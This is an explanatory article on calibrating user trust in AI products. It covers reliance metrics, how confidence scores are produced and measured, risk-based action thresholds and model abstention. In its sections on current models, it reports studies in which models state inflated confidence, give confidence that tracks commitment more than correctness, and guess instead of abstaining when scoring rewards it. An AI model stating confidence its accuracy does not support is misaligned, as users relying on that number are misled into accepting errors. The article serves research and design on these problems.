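# Explanations, confidence displays and user control for calibrating trust in AI products

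## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Trust calibration means matching a person's trust in a system to how well the system performs. The idea comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Designers of AI products adopted it because users often accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. A designer can try to reduce both errors by showing how likely an output is to be correct, explaining it, asking the user to check it, letting the user change it, or reporting afterwards how the decision turned out. How much of this a product needs depends on how likely the AI is to be correct and how much harm a wrong decision would do.

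A confidence score is a system's own estimate of the probability that an output is correct. Decision risk is how much harm a wrong decision does and how hard it is to undo. Neither determines the other. For example, a music app might suggest songs and a hospital system might suggest drug doses, all with 90% confidence. If the estimates are accurate (often they are not), about one song in ten will be a bad choice and about one dose in ten will be wrong. The listener can skip a bad song, but a wrong dose may injure a patient before anyone notices, and nobody can take it back. A sensible person would therefore play the song at once but check the dose.

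### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Much of the later work starts from Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They chose "attitude" because defining trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, or as the act of doing so, as some earlier authors had, confuses trust with other influences on behaviour. Lee and See borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. In this sequence, trust is an attitude, and reliance, which is what a person does with an output (accepts it, changes it or rejects it), is a behaviour.

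Trust does not always determine reliance. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off, because there is no time or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that someone may also distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is best.

People can rely on a system too much or too little. Overreliance means accepting wrong output. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance means rejecting correct output and so losing the benefit of a capable system, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers.

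Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches what the system can do. They considered a match on average too weak a standard, so they added two more. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. A person who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A doctor who trusts a dosing tool for adults but doubts it for infants, where it does worse, has more specific trust than a colleague with one opinion of the whole tool.

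Appropriate reliance is stricter still. It requires a person to tell right outputs from wrong ones case by case and to act on the difference, a definition that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) takes from Schemmer and colleagues. A nurse who suspects a dose is wrong but gives it anyway meets only the first requirement. Someone who knows that a system is right 90% of the time and therefore accepts everything it produces may have perfectly calibrated trust, but still accepts every one of its errors.

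Whether they could do better depends on the kind of errors the system makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that people can learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all the errors are random, the best policy is to always follow the system if it is more accurate than you are, and never follow it otherwise.

Explanations are one attempt to help users recognise errors. Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that pushed the system towards its output, such as particular words in a review. A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the output, for example that the applicant would have got the loan with a higher income. Example-based explanations show similar past cases. A language model can also write a prose rationale supporting its answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that readers tend to believe a plausible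 rationale without examining the reasoning.

### Counting what people do

When a pharmacist settles on the right dose after an AI suggested it, the pharmacist may have recognised good advice or might have chosen the same dose without it. Researchers cannot tell which from the final answer alone, so Schemmer and colleagues use a design from research on human advisers, in which the participant answers alone, sees the AI's output, and then answers again. They exclude the cases in which the first answer and the AI agree, and compute two ratios from the rest.

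- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which a person who was first wrong switches to a correct AI ÷ all cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which a person who was first right resists a wrong AI ÷ all cases in which the person was first right and the AI was wrong.

Imagine 100 conflicts over yes-or-no questions. The AI is right in 60 of them and the person in 40.

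| First answer | AI output | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct switch | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct resistance | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | 24 |

RAIR is 48/60, or 0.8, and RSR is 16/40, or 0.4. The person gets 64 answers right, compared with 40 if they had ignored the AI and 60 if they had always followed it. This passes Schemmer and colleagues' formal test for appropriate reliance where performance is the goal, which is that the person with the AI does better than either alone (they allow that other tasks may call for other levels of reliance). Yet the person also dropped 24 correct answers for wrong ones, mistakes they would not have made alone. Nobody would mind this with songs, but it matters with drug doses, and the test counts all errors alike, regardless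 of how much harm each one does.

The two ratios also have to be read together, because only a sum above 1 is a sign that the person can tell good advice from bad. In the example the sum is 1.2. Someone who switched in 72 of the 100 conflicts regardless of who was right would score about 0.72 on RAIR and 0.28 on RSR, which add up to 1.

Schemmer and colleagues had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. Among participants who got no explanations, RSR was 72% and RAIR was 30%. The researchers took the high RSR to mean that people could recognise wrong advice. But the same figures mean that participants switched in 30% of conflicts when the AI was right and in 28% when it was wrong, so they mostly kept their own answers in both cases. People do little better than chance on this task, so participants may have had little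 basis for recognising wrong advice.

A single combined score for appropriate reliance can rise simply because people follow more advice, as long as most of the advice is right, so it can hide a failure to reject wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants got no better at overriding wrong advice. They overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

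In the two-step design, people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's and tend to stay with it, which Schemmer and colleagues suspect lowered RAIR in their study. Most products show the output straight away, so the laboratory figure approximates what users do. Excluding cases where the person and the AI agree also leaves out those in which a doctor and an AI make the same mistake, which is as bad for the patient as any other mistake.

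Researchers do not all measure reliance the same way. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used an older method that counts any acceptance of wrong output as overreliance, regardless of what the person first thought. Ten used the RAIR and RSR approach, and two used a third, which measures whether the AI's influence made the decision better or worse. Overreliance rates from different studies may therefore not be comparable. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, often on tasks outside their expertise.

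### Why a trust rating is a poor substitute

Measuring trust with a questionnaire is much easier than any of this. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for people's use of generative AI, describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when experimenters varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on it. But the review adds that a high or low score cannot by itself establish good judgment. Calibration depends on how trust relates to the system's performance, and a questionnaire measures only trust. According to *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), much research still measures trust as a single overall self-report.

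In the hotel-review experiment, participants who reported more trust in the AI had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning that they took more of its good advice and also more of its bad advice. Both effects were small, but they point to the basic problem with trust as a measure. More trust moves people towards the AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. A team that raised its product's trust score could not tell from the score whether it had reduced underreliance, increased overreliance, or done both.

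Trust ratings are weak predictors of how much people rely on AI. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust correlated with following the AI's advice at 0.425 and explained about 18% of the variation. The reported correlation was negative within each explanation condition, which makes the overall figure hard to interpret. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several dimensions of trust and found that only trust in the system's competence predicted reliance, and that weakly. Students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed low trust in AI, citing hallucinations and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily. Their trust followed their view of its competence, while their reliance depended more on social considerations, which favoured the AI over a human expert.

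The reviews published in 2026 distinguish trust from trusting behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes both from trustworthiness, as one of its six principles. Raees and Papangelis observe that people can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) concludes that after a system makes mistakes, reported trust can fall without a matching fall in reliance. That would be worrying, because a survey would show users growing cautious while they kept accepting errors. But the evidence is thin, since the review covers six studies and only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately exposed people to AI errors and watched what they did.

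Counting how often people follow an AI is not enough either, unless the count separates right advice from wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot whose earlier advice had been always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and on the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants did not tell the two apart. The always-wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

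### Is calibrated trust the right target?

Some critics think calibrated trust is the wrong aim. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog, with a storm coming. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees for shelter, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The AI was right that the path was shorter, and the hiker relied on it, so by the usual measures this was a success. But the hiker needed to ask whether to continue at all, and whether speed mattered more than shelter, rather than which path was shorter.

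They argue that trust calibration assumes that someone knows the right answer, that the standard for judging the AI stays the same, and that the goals and options are fixed in advance. These assumptions hold for what decision theorists call small-world problems. In large-world problems, people work out what they want as they go along, and the AI may change what they want, which changes the standard for judging it. Deciding whether to trust the AI is then only one strategy among several, alongside waiting, turning back or asking someone with more experience.

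Benk and Sokol say that researchers apply calibration well beyond the problems it suits, not that trust is irrelevant. They propose judging decisions by the quality of the process, but concede that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice a success, however sound the reasoning behind it.

Another objection, from philosophy, is that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because trust between people seems to involve goodwill or obligation and an AI system has neither. Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, responds by starting from reliance, since nobody disputes that people can rely on things such as microwave doors and tides. Researchers can use the joint performance of the person and the system to measure whether reliance on an AI is appropriate. Trust then becomes secondary, roughly a measure of how little effort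 a person needs to spend monitoring a system they rely on appropriately. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, likewise describe complementarity, the claim that a person with an AI can outperform either alone, as a more practical alternative to the contested idea of trust, though they think it also has theoretical problems.

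This reply answers the philosophical objection, because RAIR and RSR contain no term for trust and a researcher can compute both without any view on whether machines deserve it. It is a weaker answer to Benk and Sokol, because both ratios also need a fixed question with a known right answer. Raees and Papangelis acknowledge that generative AI often produces output with no single correct version, and that few researchers have worked out how to measure appropriate reliance on it. The only standard for the song is whether the listener likes it, and the app's suggestions may themselves change what the listener likes. A pharmacist can check the dose against the patient's weight and kidney function, so it makes sense to count how often staff accept a wrong one. But even a perfect score on both ratios would not show whether the patient should be taking the drug at all.

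## Where AI confidence scores come from and how accurate they are

The music app and the hospital system in the earlier example both reported 90% confidence. A system can produce that figure in several ways, and each can be wrong for different reasons.

### How a system produces a score

The simplest case is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories. It computes a raw score, or logit, for each category, and a formula (softmax) turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. The probability of category k is

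p_k = exp(z_k) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit for that category and the sum runs over all the categories. Suppose a program that examines photographs of moles computes logits of 3 for "harmless", 1 for "suspicious" and 0 for "unclear". Softmax gives about 84%, 11% and 4%, so the program reports "harmless" with 84% confidence. Nothing in the formula guarantees that 84% of such moles are harmless. And because the probabilities must add up to 1 whatever the picture shows, a photograph of a shoe gets a confidence score too, possibly a high one.

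A language model makes the same calculation each time it writes a token (a word or part of a word), with every possible next token as a category. If the whole answer is one token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its probability can serve as a confidence score. Longer answers are harder to score because the same answer can be worded in several ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The probability is split among the three wordings, so a low probability for one does not necessarily mean the model is unsure about the city. Chat models also tend to open with words like "Certainly" or "Sure", and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that their first-token probabilities match their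 accuracy poorly. Many commercial models do not provide token probabilities.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and count how many answers agree in meaning. If eight out of ten answers mean Paris, the score is 80%. This avoids the problem of wording but takes ten times the computation, and it misses any mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty may give that year all ten times and score 100%.

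Asking a model the same question repeatedly exposes errors that a single answer hides. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. When they answered four versions of each question four times each, they got all sixteen answers right for only 85.8% of the questions on average. At least one of the sixteen answers was always right, so disagreement between the answers would have been a warning of the errors.

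Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question can be a well-calibrated confidence score, though mostly in models that few people use. Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the further training that turns them into assistants. Their explanation is that training rewards accurate predictions. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one answer for a set of questions where that answer is right 60% of the time. Moving some probability to other answers would improve its predictions, so training should remove the mismatch, provided the model can easily predict what it is about to answer. The theory implies that calibration can fail when a model reasons step by step, because the answer is hard to predict before the reasoning starts. In the experiments, step-by-step reasoning did break calibration, and so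 did the training that makes a model follow instructions. Most AI products use models with that training, and many of these models reason before answering.

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask a language model how confident it is, which takes one query and no access to the model's internals. The drawback is that the model generates the score the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model learns how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they express it. The score can still be useful. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which stated confidence did better than token probabilities for models trained to follow instructions.

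### Temperature scaling

A common repair for overconfident probabilities is temperature scaling, for which researchers usually cite *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). It divides every logit by the same number T before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

With T = 2, the mole program's logits become 1.5, 0.5 and 0, and its probabilities become 63%, 23% and 14%. A T above 1 lowers the top probability and a T below 1 raises it. To choose T, developers try different values on cases with known answers that they kept out of training, and keep the value whose probabilities best fit those answers.

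Temperature scaling never changes the order of the categories, so the program still answers "harmless" and makes the same mistakes as before. If there are only two categories, the order of the cases doesn't change either, so the mole with the highest confidence before scaling still has the highest confidence after it. Temperature scaling can therefore correct scores that are too high or too low overall, but it does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

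Some models' confidence scores need no correction. *GLiDE* (2026) reports that the plain softmax probabilities of its model for making quick decisions are off by only 2.0% on average, and attributes this to training. More than half of the model's answers had confidence above 90%, and 97.4% of those were right.

### How to measure accuracy

Researchers use two main measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

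ECE = Σ_b (n_b ÷ N) × |average confidence in band b − share right in band b|

Here N is the total number of answers and n_b the number in band b. The Brier score works answer by answer. With p_i as the confidence in answer i, and y_i as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong,

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. Suppose a system gives ten answers at 90% confidence and seven are right. All ten fall in one band, so the ECE is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. Each right answer adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 0.25.

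If the system stated 70% every time instead, its ECE would fall to zero and its Brier score to 0.21, the best possible for a fixed score here. But this would not help the user rely on the answers appropriately, because all ten would carry the same number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system can have perfect calibration by ECE and no discrimination.

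AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table also includes a system that gives 80% confidence to eight answers, seven of them right, and 20% confidence to two answers, both wrong.

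| Confidence given to the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% every time | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 80% for eight, 20% for two | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.83 |

The last system is far more useful than the one that always states 70%, because a person who checked only its two doubtful answers would catch two of the three errors. Someone who compared only ECE would choose the system that always states 70%, because its ECE is lower.

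Both measures have weaknesses. ECE depends on where the researcher draws the confidence bands. The Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 99% of the time and always states 99% confidence gets an excellent score of 0.01, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Brier scores are therefore hard to compare unless they come from the same questions.

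### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and had them state a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, recall of single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst, 0.367, with most of its stated probabilities either near 25% or above 80%.

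Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score of someone who picks one of the four options at random and always states 25% confidence. A model can score worse than this guesser and still answer far more questions correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the five, scored 0.213 but got 69% of the questions right. The guesser scores better only because their stated confidence matches their low accuracy. The comparison with people is weak because it relies on a single volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question and scored 0.105.

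The 15 models are no longer the newest. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), a document audit from September 2026, tested some later ones, including Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. It asked models from six companies each of 41 questions about invented financial documents three times. In one condition the models had only the documents that contained the answer, and in the other they had to find those documents in a folder full of irrelevant ones.

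Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90% or above for all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Fable 5 rated 97 answers in that range, with an average confidence of 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. Its scores were less accurate below 90%, as only 65% of the 20 answers it rated at 80% to 89% were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 99.9% confidence and was right 85% of the time, although its preview version had tied for first place on Confidence Bench. A model can evidently be well calibrated on one kind of question and badly calibrated on another.

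The audit is small, and its author, Sánchez, works for a company, Toryx, and plans to test source-linked evidence tools as a remedy. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong, for example when a model wrote "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", which made the models look more overconfident than they were. When the models had to search the full folder, 72% of their wrong answers had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but that share fell to about half under a provisional regrading. Sánchez concludes only that confident errors persist in substantial numbers, which seems to be as much as the data can support.

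OpenAI's GPT-6 models did better in *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images. GPT-6 Astra gave at least 90% confidence to 45% of its answers, and 98.9% of those were right. When its confidence was below 70%, it was still right 82% of the time, so those scores were too low. Its AUROC was 0.78, and GPT-6.1 Sol's was 0.79. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model in the same family, was right only 80.5% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%.

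Overconfidence is much worse on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical conjectures that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. On the 87 suitable for analysis, its forecasts averaged 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50% every time. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved four of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could have used the forecasts to choose which problems to start with, but not to predict how many would be resolved. The model also made these forecasts before attempting the problems, which is harder than judging a finished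 answer, and selecting problems by the model's own confidence tends to favor those whose chances it has overestimated.

Results on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert questions, have a similar bias because the organisers accepted only questions that leading models of the time had failed. When the exam first appeared, those models got under 10% right and had calibration errors above 80 points. The most accurate model on the leaderboard now gets 54.8% right with a calibration error of 39 points, while the second most accurate gets 46.5% right with an error of 20. These errors are root-mean-square calibration errors, which aren't directly comparable with ECE.

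### Confidence or commitment?

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than the likelihood that the answer is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to pass it on to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran compared how well the earlier ratings predicted whether the answer was right with how well they predicted whether the model would pass it on.

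Stated confidence predicted the model's decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average across all the comparisons. Token probabilities showed no such difference. In the four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80. One of these models, Gemma 4, stated 100% confidence on more than 98% of the questions in one test.

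A simpler explanation for the gap is that stated confidence might be a rough estimate of correctness, and the model withholds every answer rated below some cut-off. The rating would then predict the decision well because the decision follows from it. To test this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. If the simpler explanation were right, only noise should remain. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. In Gemma 4, the internal activity just after an answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, compared with 0.66 for correctness. When Kumaran altered that activity along a direction linked to stated confidence, the model's decisions also shifted.

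This argument depends on token probabilities being a good measure of the model's evidence for its answer. They are a worse measure in models that reason before answering, where the uncertainty is spread over many steps instead of concentrated in the final token. In four of seven comparisons with such models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did. So the finding doesn't mean designers should discard stated confidence, and many commercial products have no equally cheap alternative. But when a chatbot states 95%, part of that number reflects its readiness to give the answer, which a user will probably take as evidence that the answer is right.

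### When the data change

A model's confidence scores can be calibrated for one set of cases but not for another. Suppose a dosing tool reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 doses, 900 for adults and 100 for infants. It is right on 855 of the adult doses (95%) and 45 of the infant doses (45%). Overall, 90% are right, so the tool passes a calibration check. If a children's hospital then uses it for infants, it will still report 90% confidence in doses that are right only about 45% of the time.

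Language can have a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions in African languages and in English. In the African languages, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.561 and token probabilities had an ECE of 0.429, both very large errors. In English, the two methods were about equally well calibrated. A team that tested only in English would not have seen that token probabilities were better calibrated than stated confidence in the African languages.

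On an unfamiliar task, a confidence score can carry almost no information about whether the answer is right. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026), a small off-the-shelf language model predicted Luxembourgish users' likes. It was right 54% of the time, less often than a simple method based on each user's past habits. Its average token probability was 0.75 when it was right and 0.72 when it was wrong. Temperature scaling could have lowered both averages towards 0.54, but they would still have been almost the same.

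Confidence scores sometimes fall when a task gets harder. In *EarthRecord*, every model was less confident and less accurate on questions that needed a map than on those it could answer by calculation. GPT-6 Astra's confidence was 6 points lower on the map questions, and its accuracy was 7.5 points lower. Fable 5's confidence adjusted less in Sánchez's audit. When the model had to search the full folder, the accuracy of its answers with confidence of 90% or above fell from 94.8% to 88.9%, but their average confidence fell by only one point. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that when the data changed, calibration worsened less in recent image classifier designs than in older ones.

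Temperature scaling helps little here because developers choose T to fit the old cases. A hospital that wants to use the dosing tool for infants needs a set of infant cases with known correct doses. It can use them first to check how often the tool is right when it reports 90% confidence, and then to choose a new T.

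## How risk sets the confidence a decision needs

Suppose a hospital has corrected its dosing tool's confidence scores, so that doses scored at 97% are right 97 times in 100. Staff still have to decide whether 97% is high enough to give a dose without checking it. The answer depends on how much harm a wrong dose would do, how much time and money a check takes, and how many errors the check catches.

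### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that the AI is right and C the cost of acting on a wrong output. Let k be the verification cost, meaning the time and effort a person needs to find out whether the output is right, and d the share of errors that the check catches. Acting without a check costs (1 − p)C on average. With a check, the person pays k every time and still suffers the errors that the check misses, so the average cost is k + (1 − p)(1 − d)C. Acting unchecked is better when

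(1 − p)dC < k

which is the same as

p > 1 − k ÷ (dC)

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest probability of being right at which acting without a check is worth it.

The figures in these two examples are invented. If a bad song causes the listener 10 cents' worth of annoyance, and a preview takes 5 cents' worth of effort and always reveals a bad song, then C = 0.10, k = 0.05 and d = 1, and the threshold is 50%. If a wrong drug dose costs $50,000, a pharmacist's check costs $20, and the pharmacist catches 80% of the errors, the threshold is 1 − 20 ÷ 40,000, or 99.95%. Putting a price on an injured patient is uncomfortable, but a hospital does so implicitly whenever it decides how many pharmacists to employ.

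At 97% confidence, 30 doses in every 1,000 are wrong. Checking all 1,000 costs $20,000 and catches 24 of the errors, which saves $1.2 million. So 97% is far too low for the dose, although it is much higher than the song needs. Because the confidence needed depends on the risk, a label such as "high confidence" can't have one meaning across products, and may not have one even within a product. For example, if an overdose of some vitamin costs only $500 in extra monitoring, the same $20 check is worthwhile only below 95% confidence, so 97% is enough.

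Making checks cheaper raises the threshold, so more doses are worth checking. If displaying the patient's weight and kidney function next to the dose cut the cost of a check to $2, the threshold for the dangerous drug would rise to 99.995%.

Thresholds this high are also hard to use because few confidence scores are accurate enough to support them. To show with 95% confidence that a tool is right at least 99.95% of the time, a hospital would need about 6,000 test doses in a row without an error.

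### When a check is worthless or harmful

A check is worthless if the person making it can't detect the error. If a nurse has no way to tell a right dose from a wrong one, d is zero, and the check costs $20 and prevents nothing. A confirmation button would slow the nurse down without making any patient safer. When d is zero, the formula favours acting unchecked at any level of confidence, but only because it compares acting with checking and leaves out other choices, such as asking someone who can detect the error or not using the tool at all.

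Checks can also do harm, because people sometimes overturn right answers. Let f be the share of right outputs that the check overturns and W the cost of each one. The average cost with a check becomes k + (1 − p)(1 − d)C + pfW, and the threshold becomes

p > (dC − k) ÷ (dC + fW)

Suppose the pharmacist replaces 1% of right doses with wrong ones, each as harmful as an error by the tool. The threshold falls from 99.95% to 98.7%, so a dose at 97% still needs a check. If the pharmacist replaces 5% of right doses, the threshold falls to 94.1%, and checking at 97% does more harm than good. Out of 1,000 doses at 97%, the pharmacist would catch 24 wrong ones but replace 48 or 49 right ones. In practice, when a pharmacist wrongly doubts a dose, the result is often only a phone call, which makes W much smaller than C. Even so, a designer needs to know how often a check causes underreliance as well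 as how often it prevents overreliance.

### Acting, asking or declining

The idea of comparing the chance of an error with the cost of avoiding it goes back at least to Chow's 1970 paper on pattern recognition, as Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, and Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, note. Under Chow's rule, a machine should reject a case instead of classifying it whenever the probability of an error is greater than the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If a person then gets every rejected case right, this is the action threshold above with d = 1. Raising the threshold means fewer errors but more rejected cases for somebody to deal with.

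The harm from declining to answer depends on what the user can do instead. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an injured person who asks a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who has only watched television dramas about lawyers should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a claim in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. A person with no lawyer to turn to loses more when the friend declines, so the friend needs less confidence to answer.

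Software can also ask the user before acting. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), described LookOut, an experimental assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program Outlook. LookOut read each email that the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead and drafted the appointment, whichever had the highest expected value. Suppose the outcomes have these values on a scale from 0 to 1:

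| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If q is the probability that the user wants an appointment, acting is worth q on average, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.2q, and doing nothing is worth 1 − 0.8q. Doing nothing is best when q is below 40%, asking is best between 40% and 75%, and acting is best above 75%. Asking is best in the middle range because an unwanted question annoys the user less than an unwanted appointment, although a user who wants the appointment is better off without the question.

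Horvitz pointed out that these thresholds change with the situation. An unwanted window bothers a user more when they are absorbed in another task, so the threshold for acting rises. A user in a hurry loses more if LookOut does nothing, so the threshold falls. Users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly. LookOut could also do less when it was unsure. If it could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

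### Do language models abstain when they should?

A language model could in principle apply such a threshold itself. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. Answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only if

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating a rule like this in the question. Most benchmarks score a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same, so a model loses nothing by guessing. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made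 far fewer errors.

Stating the rule has had mixed results. Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models of 2025, and as Moon reports, all four abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, each scored worse than it would have by always abstaining. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) raised the penalty as high as 100 points, which implies a threshold of 99%, and found that models almost never abstained and that their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

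The wording of the rule might explain part of the disagreement. Kalai and colleagues offered a reward for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues threatened a penalty for errors. Zong and colleagues found that the reward for abstaining affected models' behaviour most, but models still did not follow the stated payoffs closely. In one test, GPT-5 mini earned 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one and earned 0.4 for abstaining, so it should have answered only when it was more than 70% likely to be right. It answered 56% of the questions and got 64.5% of those right, whereas a model that followed the rule with well-calibrated confidence would have got at least 70% right.

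A model can abstain more often without applying the confidence threshold in its instructions. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that one extra line, which limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Abstention had little room to rise, since the models already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold. But without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold went up, when it should have risen. A product team that writes "answer only if you are 90% sure" into its instructions may get a more cautious model, but can't be sure that the model is applying the 90% threshold.

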